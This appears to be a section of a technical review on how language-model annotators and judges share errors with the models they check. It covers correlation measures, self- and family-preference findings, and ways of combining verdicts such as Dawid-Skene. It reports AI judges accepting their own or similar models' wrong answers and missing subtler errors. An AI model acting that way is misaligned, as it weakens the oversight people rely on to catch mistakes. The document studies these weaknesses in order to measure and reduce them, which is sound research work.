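Here φ = (150 × 550 − 50 × 250) / √(200 × 800 × 400 × 600) = 0.36. The value of φ does not depend on which wrong answer each model gave, so two models that fail on the same questions for unrelated reasons get a high φ.

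Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA that counts different wrong answers as disagreement. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

κ*p* = (*c*obs − *c*exp) / (1 − *c*exp)

The observed agreement, *c*obs, is the probability that the two models pick the same option, averaged over the questions. For one question it is the sum over the options of *p*₁(option) × *p*₂(option), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that the models assign. If only the chosen answers are available, each gets a probability of 1. The expected agreement is

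*c*exp = *p̄*₁*p̄*₂ + (1 − *p̄*₁)(1 − *p̄*₂) × average of 1/(*m* − 1)

where *p̄* is a model's average probability for the correct option and *m* is the number of options. In the example, *c*obs = (550 + 90)/1,000 = 0.64 and *c*exp = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 1/3 = 0.507, so κ*p* = 0.27. Zero means that the models agree no more than independent models with the same accuracies would.

Differences in question difficulty alone can produce a positive φ, so a positive value doesn't prove that two models share a belief. Suppose two models err independently, on 10% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, and half of the questions are hard. Both are wrong on 13% of questions, although multiplying their overall error rates of 30% gives only 9%. φ is then 0.19. Measuring how often the models give the same answer when both are wrong avoids this problem, but they may agree only because most models that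 err on a question choose the same wrong option. Mistakes in the answer key also inflate this rate. If two models both give the true answer to a question with a wrong key, they count as sharing an error.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using two public leaderboards. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, pairs did so 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often than others, by 2.2 percentage points on HELM and 6.6 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more often. On HELM, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy added about 5.5 points, more than twice the effect of a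 shared company. An annotator from a different company may therefore still make many of the policy's mistakes, especially if both models are strong.

### How shared mistakes distort an annotator's verdicts

Shared wrong answers lead directly to missed errors if the annotator solves the problem itself and accepts whatever matches its own answer. In the example above, it would accept the 550 answers that both models got right and the 90 on which they made the same mistake. It would rate the policy at 64%, when the true figure is 60%. In general,

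overrating = share of questions where both give the same wrong answer − share where the policy is right and the annotator is wrong

For a stronger policy, the second share is larger. Suppose the policy is wrong on only 100 questions, the annotator is wrong on 80 of them, and their wrong answers match on 48. The annotator would accept 828 answers and estimate the policy's accuracy at 82.8%, when it is really 90%. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used the most accurate model from each company as a judge in this way. Judges overrated models weaker than themselves, particularly those from their own company, and underrated stronger ones.

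Real annotators also read the solution, but they often still rely on their own answer. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked at correct solutions that annotators had rejected. On hard problems, the annotator's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of these cases.

Goel and colleagues had judges mark free-text answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. They gave the models the same questions in multiple-choice form to calculate CAPA, a measure of similarity, for pairs drawn from nine judges and 39 other models. Judges accepted more answers from models that resembled them. The correlation between similarity and the share of answers accepted was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, after controlling for the judged model's accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although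 the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

This study measures similarity from multiple-choice answers, so it reflects what the models know and get wrong, not how they write. That favours shared beliefs over familiar wording as the explanation, although models that answer alike often write alike too. The share of answers accepted includes both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show how much sensitivity fell.

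### Stronger policies make subtler errors

Zhou and colleagues had 15 models each judge whole solutions written by all 15. They counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right. To compare policies fairly, they calculated sensitivity only on problems that every policy had got wrong at least once. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B.

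That pair of figures could reflect a shared belief, since Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B have the same developer. But sensitivity fell as the policy got stronger for nearly all the annotators, regardless of family, and in all three subject areas, which suggests that the cause is mainly subtler errors. An independent model also found fewer surface errors, such as contradictions, in the stronger policies' solutions. When a strong policy overlooked a case early on, the rest of its solution was often consistent with the mistake, so the later steps didn't reveal it.

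*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) reports a similar result with a single annotator, GPT-4o-mini, on grade-school problems. The share of wrong solutions that the annotator accepted rose from 12% for a policy with 0.5 billion parameters to 55% for one with 14 billion. Some of this increase may come from mistakes in the answer key, because an annotator that rightly accepts a correct solution is counted as missing an error if the key marks that solution wrong. If 1% of the answers in the key are wrong, they account for 2% of the apparent errors of a policy that fails half the problems, but 20% of those of a policy that fails 5%.

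Comparing policies on equally hard problems doesn't make their errors equally easy to find, because a problem's difficulty is a poor guide to how subtle the errors in its solutions are. Zhou and colleagues found that annotators wrongly rejected more correct solutions on harder problems, but the share of incorrect solutions they caught showed no consistent trend. In ProcessBench, annotators located fewer errors on harder problems, possibly because they had to name the right step, which is a stricter test than rejecting a solution.

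### Checking one's own family

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared how models judged their own solutions, those of other models in their family, and those of models from other families on nine tasks. It scored whole solutions by their final answers. Annotators that were better at solving the problems tended to accept more of their own and their family's wrong solutions, but slightly fewer of those from other families.

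Subtle errors could produce much of this pattern without any shared beliefs. A strong model checking its own work is checking a strong policy, whereas the other families include many weak ones. The measured benefit of checking also has a ceiling. Lu and colleagues subtract the policy's accuracy from the share of accepted solutions that are correct, so a policy that is right 90% of the time can gain at most ten points.

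More direct evidence comes from 108 pairings of annotators and policies from different families. Annotators accepted more wrong solutions when their own solutions were more similar to the policy's, as measured by comparing numerical representations of the text. However, strong models may resemble each other because they solve more problems correctly, so this similarity probably reflects strength as well as shared mistakes.

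A model that checks its work while solving a problem has already removed the errors it can easily see, and it is likely to miss the remaining ones again. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's.

The evidence closest to first-error labels comes from Pandit and colleagues, who tested three models both as policies and as annotators of individual steps. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each caught a smaller share of the wrong steps in Gemini's solutions than in the other two models' solutions. If the only problem were Gemini overlooking its own mistakes, GPT-5 should have found them easier to catch. Gemini's errors were evidently hard for both models, and any tendency of Gemini to miss its own errors would add to that difficulty.

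Gemini may also have been lenient with its own writing. It accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but 85.1% of those in GPT-5's, though GPT-5's correct steps may have been harder for it to follow. GPT-5 also accepted its own correct steps more readily, but its rates varied less. Claude Sonnet 4's errors were the easiest for all three annotators to catch. These figures count every wrong step, so they don't measure sensitivity to first errors.

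### Separating own errors from hard errors

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, ran a test that separates these explanations much better. Six open models answered questions about medical images, then each judged every wrong answer from all six without being told which model had written it, giving 122,364 judgements. The researchers fitted a regression that allowed some annotators to be more lenient than others, some policies' errors to be more convincing, and each question to be harder for some annotators than for others. They then estimated how much more readily each annotator accepted its own wrong answers than the other models'.

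All six models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A model that accepts half of other models' wrong answers (odds of 1) would accept 70% of its own at the lowest ratio and 90% at the highest. Its sensitivity would fall from 50% on other models' errors to 30% or 10% on its own.

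To see how much of this was general leniency, Jin and colleagues ran another test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model accepted its own answers than other models' answers, after adjustment. In the last column, a ratio above 1 means the model favored its own answers more strongly among wrong answers than among right ones.

| Annotator | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Ratio of the two effects, in odds |
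|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 36.0 | 10.0 | 3.52 |
| Lingshu | 18.7 | 4.8 | 1.66 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | 18.1 | 8.1 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-VL | 14.0 | 13.1 | 0.94 |
| MedGemma | 13.0 | 14.0 | 0.82 |
| Phi-4 | 5.8 | 12.9 | 0.72 |

On average, the models favoured their own answers by 17.6 points when these were wrong and 10.5 when they were right. The difference of 7.1 points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0) is the part specific to errors. Without Gemma-4, the average difference for the other five models is only about 3.3 points. HuatuoGPT-Vision's difference of ten points disappears when measured in odds, and none of the six ratios is individually statistically significant. There is therefore strong evidence that these models prefer their own answers, but weaker evidence that this preference reflects shared false beliefs.

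Jin and colleagues also had the models answer again without seeing the original answer. In 79% of the cases that had been wrong, the new answer repeated the mistake or was compatible with it. This suggests that the models would often have made the same mistake themselves, and weren't just accepting the answer they were shown. The models are small and judged short answers about images, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for frontier models checking a proof.

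### Preference for familiar text

Directly comparing a model's scores for its own work with its scores for other models' work is unreliable, because the quality of the work differs. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports raw scores for ten recent judges. Kimi K2.6 scored its own outputs 1.09 points higher than other models' outputs, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for confounders.

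*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) applied such a control to four earlier studies of self-preference, in which a judge chose between two answers, one of them its own. When the judge's own answer was the worse one, the researchers replaced it with an equally bad answer from another model. If the judge still chose the bad answer, self-preference couldn't be the reason. On average, the judge's uncertainty on hard questions accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods had measured. On a reading test, for example, Llama-3.1-8B favoured its own wrong answers with an average probability of 33.5%, 7.6 points less than for other models' wrong answers. Some of the effect remained in other cases, such as Gemma-2-9B's judgements of open-ended answers.

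This control doesn't rule out shared errors, because the replacement answer may contain the same error as the original. A judge prone to that error would then accept both answers, and the subtraction would remove the effect of the shared error along with that of uncertainty. The control isolates a judge's preference for its own version of a wrong answer. The regression by Jin and colleagues has the same limitation, so it may underestimate the effect of errors that several models share.

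Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested whether models prefer answers from related models. Judges from four model families chose between answers by other models from the same four families, so no judge evaluated its own answers. The table shows the support that answers from Qwen and Yi received, where 0.5 means they won half of their comparisons.

| Answers from | Support from the same family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Same judge's average support for the other families' answers |
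|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.460 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.501 |

The first two columns compare different judges on the same answers, and they show a preference of 0.076 for both the Qwen and Yi judges. The average over the four families was 0.067. Comparing the first and last columns makes the Qwen judge seem strongly biased (+0.160) and the Yi judge unbiased (−0.004), but that comparison is also affected by answer quality, since Qwen's answers were the strongest in the test and Yi's the weakest.

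Familiarity could explain much of this. Text from the judges' own family was more predictable to them, and the estimated same-family effect fell by 61% when Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their regression. They present this result as descriptive and don't claim that it proves a cause. A false statement can also be predictable because the judge makes the same error, so controlling for predictability may remove part of the shared-error effect as well.

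A test can avoid some of these problems by changing only where an error seems to come from. Han cites one such test by Tsui (2025) on 14 open models. On average, the models missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves, although they caught the same errors in text from outside. A false belief should have led them to miss the errors in both cases, so at least some of these failures must have another cause.

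### A crossed test

Apart from the step labels of Pandit and colleagues, these results concern short answers or whole solutions. None of them shows how often each annotator exactly locates the first error in each policy's traces. A reader who needs this figure for a particular pair can have every annotator label every policy's traces on the same problems. The physics traces of Yeadon and colleagues could be a starting point, because two of their eight annotators, Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each share a developer with one of the three policies. But 107 erroneous traces are only enough to detect a large effect.

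The following illustrative table has three annotators and three policies, from families X, Y and Z. Each cell shows the percentage of a policy's 100 erroneous traces that an annotator flags.

| Annotator | Policy X | Policy Y | Policy Z | Own family minus average of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | **68** | 70 | 50 | +8 |
| Y | 70 | **48** | 40 | −7 |
| Z | 75 | 65 | **33** | −37 |

I built these numbers by adding an effect for each annotator and each policy, then subtracting 12 points from every same-family cell, so every annotator has the same 12-point penalty on its own family's errors. The last column misleadingly shows annotator X doing better on its own family's errors and annotator Z doing much worse, because policy X's errors are easy to find and policy Z's are hard for every annotator.

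Comparing annotators on the same policy isn't enough either, because some annotators flag more than others. Awuni and colleagues could make this comparison because their design gave every judge the same total support to distribute. Here it gives −4.5 points for policy X, −19.5 for Y and −12 for Z. In a balanced table, averaging over all the families removes the differences between annotators and between policies. The same-family cells average 49.7% and the others 61.7%, which recovers the effect of −12 points.

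Real data are rarely balanced, because policies make different numbers of errors and make them on different problems. A regression can adjust for this:

log-odds(flagged) = annotator + policy + *b* × difficulty + *s* × same family + problem

The annotator term captures how strict the annotator is in general, and the policy term captures how subtle the policy's errors are. Difficulty can be measured as the share of other models that fail the problem. The last term is a random effect that accounts for errors being easier to find in some problems than in others. The coefficient *s* is the extra effect of the annotator and policy belonging to the same family. It is about −0.5 in the table, so the odds of flagging an error are about 40% lower when the two share a family.

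The test then takes five steps:

1. Choose at least three policies and three annotators, including the pair of interest and some models from other families. Hide the names of the policies from the annotators.
2. Collect traces by every policy on the same problems and have experts label the first errors. Keep the clean traces.
3. Fit the regression to the erroneous traces, once for whether the annotator flagged the trace and once for whether it named the right step. An annotator that misses its family's first error may still flag a later step, which would hide the effect in the first fit.
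4. Fit the same regression to the clean traces, with passing the trace as the outcome. If annotators also pass more of their own family's clean traces, at least part of *s* is leniency. If they don't, *s* is better evidence of shared errors.
5. Have each annotator solve the problems too, and record where it makes the same mistake as a policy. If it misses that mistake in every policy's traces, a false belief is the likely cause, whatever the family.

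The annotator term can change with the kind of task. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 was strict when judging coding agents but more permissive with research agents, and that Claude Opus 4.7 showed the opposite pattern. Traces from different tasks therefore need separate annotator terms or separate tests.

The fewer erroneous traces there are, the larger an effect must be for the test to detect it. If the labels in the illustrative table were independent, the effect of −12 points would have a 95% confidence interval from about −19 to −5. With only 25 erroneous traces per policy, the interval would run from about −25 to +1, so the test could not rule out an effect of zero.

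Labels on the same problem are usually not independent, however. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's errors on answers to the same problem. At that correlation, eight answers to one problem carry only as much information as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7 independent ones. Many of those errors came from misreading the form of an answer, such as a fraction or an interval, so the correlation may be different for first errors. To account for the correlation, researchers can resample whole problems with all their traces and labels, refit the regression each time, and take the confidence interval from the spread of the results. For a fixed number of traces, spreading them over more problems gives a more precise estimate.

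If *s* is clearly negative and the clean traces show no leniency, an annotator from another family should find more of the policy's errors. If the policy term is low, changing families will help little, and the options are a stronger annotator, more compute or more human labels. An *s* near zero doesn't make it safe to reuse a sensitivity measured on another policy, because the policy term may still differ. The result applies only to the version of the policy tested, since training against the annotator can change which errors the policy makes.

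## Combining several annotators

If one annotator misses some of a policy's errors, others may catch them. How much using several annotators helps depends on the rule for combining their verdicts and on how often they make the same mistakes.

### When a majority vote helps

The usual case for voting rests on the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. Suppose every member of a panel is right with the same probability *p*, *p* is above one half, and the members err independently. The majority is then right more often than any one member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. The accuracy of a three-member panel is *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), so if each member is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time. If *p* is below one half, larger panels do worse.

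When annotators mark errors, the condition applies separately to erroneous and clean traces:

| | One annotator | Majority of 3 | Majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Sensitivity of 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Specificity of 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.999 |

The last two rows roughly describe Kimi K3 on the physics traces. A majority vote among such annotators would raise almost no false alarms but would miss more errors than any single annotator. If the panel instead had nine independent annotators and flagged a trace when at least three of them did, it would catch 77% of the errors and wrongly flag 5% of the clean traces. The best threshold depends on the panel, so researchers need some labelled traces to choose it.

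Weak members can also make a panel less reliable. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a learned combination of nine verifiers scored 52.3%, while the best single verifier scored 59.3%. The researchers attribute this to the weak verifiers and the small training set. Voting also doesn't correct mistakes that the voters repeat. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tested models on finding the first invalid step in solutions to linear equations, and found that majority voting could amplify their systematic mistakes.

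### Voting on a step number

Annotators who agree that a trace contains an error may still name different steps. Suppose five annotators return −1 ("no error"), −1, 3, 4 and 5. If the most common answer wins, the result is −1, although three of the five found an error. This could easily happen in practice, because most verdicts on the erroneous physics traces of Yeadon and colleagues flagged some step, but "no error" was still more common than the right step.

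Voting first on whether the trace contains an error avoids this problem. Here three of the five annotators flag the trace, so the location is chosen only from steps 3, 4 and 5. The median, step 4, is a sensible choice if the annotators found the same error and disagree about where it starts. If they found different errors, the median can mislead. For example, with flags on steps 2, 9 and 10, the median is step 9, but the flag on step 2 may be the correct one. A person or another model then has to check step 2.

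Requiring a strict majority of annotators to agree on one exact step is usually too demanding. In *CatchBench* (2026), eleven models looked for the decisive mistake in 126 failed agent runs, and eight of them each found it in 33% to 45% of the runs. When annotators are each right less than half the time, Condorcet's theorem gives no reason to expect a majority to form on the right step.

*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on the 200 traces of Hard2Verify. Each annotator listed the faulty steps independently, and the researchers then compared a strict majority vote on each step, a rule that accepts any annotator's flag, and a debate among the annotators. The scores below are the harmonic mean of the share of wrong steps caught and the share of correct steps left alone, and they cover all wrong steps, not just the first errors.

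| Panel | Best member | Majority | Any flag | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and four other strong models | 83.9 | 75.0 | 81.5 | 84.4 |
| The same without GPT-5.4 | 73.7 | 70.5 | 82.0 | 81.7 |
| Five large open models | 69.4 | 59.3 | 79.3 | 80.2 |
| Five smaller open models | 65.4 | 54.9 | 79.4 | 80.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B, three runs | 69.3 | 67.4 | 80.2 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, three runs | 60.7 | 54.5 | 73.5 | 72.5 |

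In each of the six panels, the majority vote did worse than the best annotator. The five smaller open models each caught between 34% and 50% of the wrong steps, and their majority vote caught 38%. Counting a step as wrong if any of the five flagged it raised this to 79%, because different models caught different steps.

In the debate, a moderator that cannot see the trace chooses who speaks and asks the annotators to defend or withdraw their objections. It accepts an objection if a majority endorses it or if no annotator contests it. Debate beat the any-flag rule in four of the six panels, but by at most 2.9 points, so most of the benefit came from pooling the annotators' findings. The main practical advantage of debate is that it produces a single list of objections without duplicates. Three runs of gpt-oss-120B, including the debate, cost $12.35 for all 200 traces, while one pass with Claude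 Opus 4.6 cost $79.13 and scored 73.7.

Counting a step as wrong if any model flags it works less well when errors are rare. In Hard2Verify, 42% of the steps are wrong. Based on the published figures for the five smaller models, this any-flag rule wrongly flags about 20% of correct steps, and the majority rule about 2%. If only 5% of steps were wrong and these rates stayed the same, about 17% of flags would be right under the any-flag rule, compared with about half under the majority rule.

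### The Dawid-Skene model

A majority vote gives every annotator the same weight. Researchers who knew each annotator's sensitivity α and specificity β could weight the votes instead. If the annotators err independently, Bayes' rule gives

log-odds(trace is erroneous) = log[π/(1 − π)] + sum over annotators of the vote's weight

where π is the share of erroneous traces. A flag has the weight log[α/(1 − β)], and a pass has the weight log[(1 − α)/β], which is negative for any annotator better than chance.

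Estimating α and β normally requires reference labels. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate them from the votes alone. The paper is about errors in patient records, but the method applies to any items that several annotators have labelled.

The model assumes that each trace *i* has a true label that nobody observes. A share π*k* of the traces belongs to class *k*. Each annotator *j* has a *confusion matrix* θ*j*, whose entry θ*j*(*k*, *l*) is the probability that the annotator answers *l* when the truth is *k*. With two classes, the matrix contains the sensitivity, the specificity and their complements. If the annotators are independent once the true label is fixed, the probability of the votes *y* on trace *i* is

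P(*y*ᵢ) = Σ*k* π*k* × Π*j* θ*j*(*k*, *y*ᵢ*j*)

If the true labels were known, researchers could find the confusion matrices by counting. If the matrices were known, Bayes' rule would give the probable labels. *Expectation-maximisation* starts with a guess and alternates between the two:

1. Expectation: use the current π and θ to compute the probability *p*ᵢ(*k*) that trace *i* belongs to class *k*. This is π*k* × Π*j* θ*j*(*k*, *y*ᵢ*j*), divided by the same expression summed over all classes.
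2. Maximisation: use these probabilities as fractional labels and count again. The new π*k* is the average of *p*ᵢ(*k*), and the new θ*j*(*k*, *l*) is the sum of *p*ᵢ(*k*) over the traces that annotator *j* labelled *l*, divided by the sum over all traces.

No round can make the observed votes less probable under the model. Dawid and Skene describe the procedure as slow but sure.

In this example, annotators A, B and C each give a yes/no verdict on 100 traces. The majority vote supplies the first guess.

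| Who flagged the trace | Traces | Majority | P(erroneous), first round | P(erroneous), final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 15 | Erroneous | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| A and B | 9 | Erroneous | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| A and C | 3 | Erroneous | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| B and C | 3 | Erroneous | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| A only | 7 | Clean | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| B only | 7 | Clean | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| C only | 14 | Clean | 0.02 | 0.003 |
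| Nobody | 42 | Clean | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The majority marked 30 of the 100 traces as erroneous, so π starts at 0.30. A flagged 27 of these 30 and 7 of the other 70, so its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90. B has the same figures. C flagged 21 of the 30 and 14 of the 70, so its sensitivity is 0.70 and its specificity is 0.80.

For a trace that only A and C flagged, the odds of an error start at 0.30/0.70. A's flag multiplies them by 0.90/0.10, B's pass by 0.10/0.90 and C's flag by 0.70/0.20. The resulting odds are 1.5, a probability of 0.60. Counting again with the probabilities for all traces lowers π to 0.29 and C's sensitivity and specificity to 0.64 and 0.77, which completes one iteration.

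After many rounds, the estimates settle. The share of erroneous traces is estimated at 25%. A and B each have a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.87, while C has a sensitivity of 0.65 and a specificity of 0.75. The model now classifies as correct the six traces that C and one other annotator flagged, against the majority vote.

The method requires each class to mean the same thing in every trace. Step numbers don't meet this requirement, because step 3 can be a different kind of step in each trace. When annotators mark the first error, the method is therefore better suited to combining their verdicts on whether the trace contains an error than the step numbers they chose.

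### When two annotators share their mistakes

The model gave A and B high ratings because they agreed with each other more often than with C. If they agreed because they share blind spots, the same votes could have come from a very different set of true labels:

| Who flagged the trace | Traces | Actually erroneous | Dawid-Skene label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 15 | 15 | Erroneous |
| A and B | 9 | 1 | Erroneous |
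| C and either A or B | 6 | 6 | Clean |
| A only or B only | 14 | 0 | Clean |
| C only | 14 | 12 | Clean |
| Nobody | 42 | 0 | Clean |

Here C makes only three mistakes in 100 traces. A and B each make 30 mistakes, 20 of them on the same traces. The Dawid-Skene labels are wrong on 26 traces and the majority vote on 20. The votes are identical in both cases, so no one could tell from them that Dawid-Skene does worse here.

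The more alike the two annotators are, the worse this problem becomes. If B were an exact copy of A, the best fit would treat their shared vote as the truth and give both a perfect score, however accurate C was.

Knowing each annotator's true sensitivity and specificity is not always enough to combine their votes correctly. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, constructed an example with three annotators, two of which nearly always vote alike. On an item where those two disagree, the correct probability of the positive class is 3.8%, but a calculation that uses the right error rates and assumes independence gives 96.8%.

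### Modelling difficulty and dependence

The number of annotators limits how many unknowns a statistical model can estimate from their votes. Three annotators produce eight patterns of yes/no votes, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. With three annotators, the basic Dawid-Skene model has seven unknowns (π and two rates per annotator), so the votes are just enough. Two annotators give only three numbers for five unknowns. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied Dawid-Skene to two language models, but used 400 human labels to set the starting values.

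Even with enough annotators, swapping the names "erroneous" and "clean" leaves the fit unchanged, so researchers have to choose between the two labelings, usually by assuming that most annotators are better than chance. Allowing annotators A and B to be correlated adds two more unknowns, one for each class, and three annotators are then no longer enough.

GLAD, a model from 2009, adds the difficulty of each item. The probability of a correct label is 1/(1 + e^(−*a*/*d*)), where *a* is the annotator's ability and *d* is the item's difficulty. This explains why annotators tend to fail on the same items. But for an annotator with positive ability, the probability never falls below one half, no matter how hard the item is, so GLAD cannot represent a plausible false lemma that fools nearly everyone.

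*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models a hidden influence other than quality, such as a preference for long answers, that affects several annotators at once. One version of the method looks for three groups of annotators that are independent of one another once the quality and the hidden influence are fixed. Another assumes that the hidden factors affect the annotators in unrelated (orthogonal) ways. By default, the method then treats the factor that explains the most shared variation as quality, although a small set of human labels can be used to identify the quality factor instead. If the annotators' strongest common tendency is to accept fluent but false steps, the default would wrongly treat that tendency as quality.

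The table shows how often each method gave the right label on six datasets, using 11 to 20 small judges. The first dataset is about toxic comments. In the others, judges chose between two responses.

| Dataset | Majority | Dawid-Skene | GLAD | CARE, orthogonal factors | CARE, three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 69.1% | 73.5% | 69.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 54.6% | 51.0% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
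| PKU-Better | 70.1% | 55.1% | 69.7% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU-Safer | 69.8% | 54.8% | 67.1% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 61.2% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 60.0% | 70.5% | 71.8% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

The three-group version of CARE beat majority vote on all six datasets. Dawid-Skene gained 10 points on one dataset but lost 15 on two others, so using it without reference labels is risky.

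Balasubramanian and colleagues model the correlation between each pair of annotators. With six annotators and between 1,000 and 3,000 unlabelled items, their best version reached 90% accuracy on relevance, 79% on toxicity and 68% on summaries. A weighted vote that assumed independence reached 82%, 72% and 61%. These gains are substantial, but nobody has shown that such a model helps locate the first error in a piece of reasoning.

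### The effective number of votes

A simpler approach is to measure how much independent information a panel contains. Let φ be the phi coefficient between two annotators' mistakes, averaged over all pairs of annotators. If the *k* annotators have similar error rates, the variance of their average error is 1 + (*k* − 1)φ times what it would be under independence. The panel is then as precise as a smaller number of independent annotators:

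effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

As *k* grows, this approaches 1/φ. At φ = 0.4, even an unlimited panel is worth only 2.5 votes.

Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer for each of 1,000 items was taken to be the majority label of 100 people. The mean correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. The models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%. In a simulation where the models kept their individual error rates but erred independently, the majority vote was right on about 94%, a gap of 22 points. On two similar datasets, the gaps were 14.0 and 7.6 points, and the best single model beat the majority vote on both.

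Part of the gap may come from the items themselves. People disagreed strongly on a third of them, and models that share a defensible minority reading all count as wrong. The simulation accounted for difficulty only by sorting items into three groups by human disagreement, which may not match what is difficult for a model. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes.

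Choosing models from different companies did not help much. The three most correlated pairs each contained models from two different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Replacing the majority vote with other aggregation methods also helped little. Dawid-Skene did worse than the majority vote on the main dataset (70.7%), and at best it closed 10.5% of the gap, on another dataset. Kohli puts the limit for stable methods at 11%, even when they use the reference labels to set the weights. Weights based on the correlations closed 20.6% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than the majority vote on another.

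In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied judges that choose the better of two answers. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. The mean correlation between judges was 0.21, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent votes.

They also showed how this can mislead a comparison between two systems. With 100 pairs of answers and ten judges, an analyst might treat the 1,000 votes as independent, although the ten votes on one pair tend to be wrong together. In one category of questions, treating the votes as independent produced a significant difference in 79% of resampled sets of 100 pairs, compared with 52% when each pair counted as a single observation. In 28% of the sets, the result was significant only with pooled votes. That last share was 22% for factual questions but at most 2% for mathematics and for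 following precise instructions. Likewise, if ten annotators label 100 traces, the sample size is 100.

More accurate models shared more of their mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on one dataset, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 effective (independent) votes. Their majority vote still reached 93.3% accuracy, against 91.5% for a mixed panel of 11 models worth 3.8 effective votes. Effective votes measure how much the members add to one another, so a panel of strong but similar models can have fewer of them and still be the better choice.

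The measure can improve while the panel gets less accurate. Hossain and colleagues simulated a failure concentrated among the judges that were most sensitive to the order of the two answers. As the majority vote became less accurate, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the panel's apparent worth rose from 3.4 votes to 6.0. A panel with a low correlation between votes therefore still needs its accuracy checked against reference labels.

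None of these tasks involves finding the first error in a trace, where the correlations may be different. The results of Wang and colleagues allow a rough calculation for individual steps. Their three runs of gpt-oss-120B caught 52.3%, 53.5% and 55.3% of the wrong steps. Of all the wrong steps, 74.1% were caught by at least one run and 52.4% by at least two, so 34.6% were caught by all three. If the runs had been independent, the expected figure would be 15.5%. The implied correlation between runs is 0.47, so the three were worth about 1.5 independent votes.

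For the panel of four different models without GPT-5.4, the same reasoning gives only a range for φ, from 0.18 to 0.55. This is similar to the correlations in the other studies, but it includes steps that build on an earlier mistake. An annotator that misses the first error will often miss the rest, so its misses cluster within traces. Measuring φ for first errors alone requires using one verdict per trace.

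### What disagreement is good for

Researchers can use disagreement between annotators to choose which traces a person should check. A simple measure is *vote entropy*, −*q* log *q* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of annotators that flag the trace. It is zero when they all agree and highest when they split evenly. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) also ranks items by the entropy of the Dawid-Skene probability, which depends on which annotators disagreed as well as how many.

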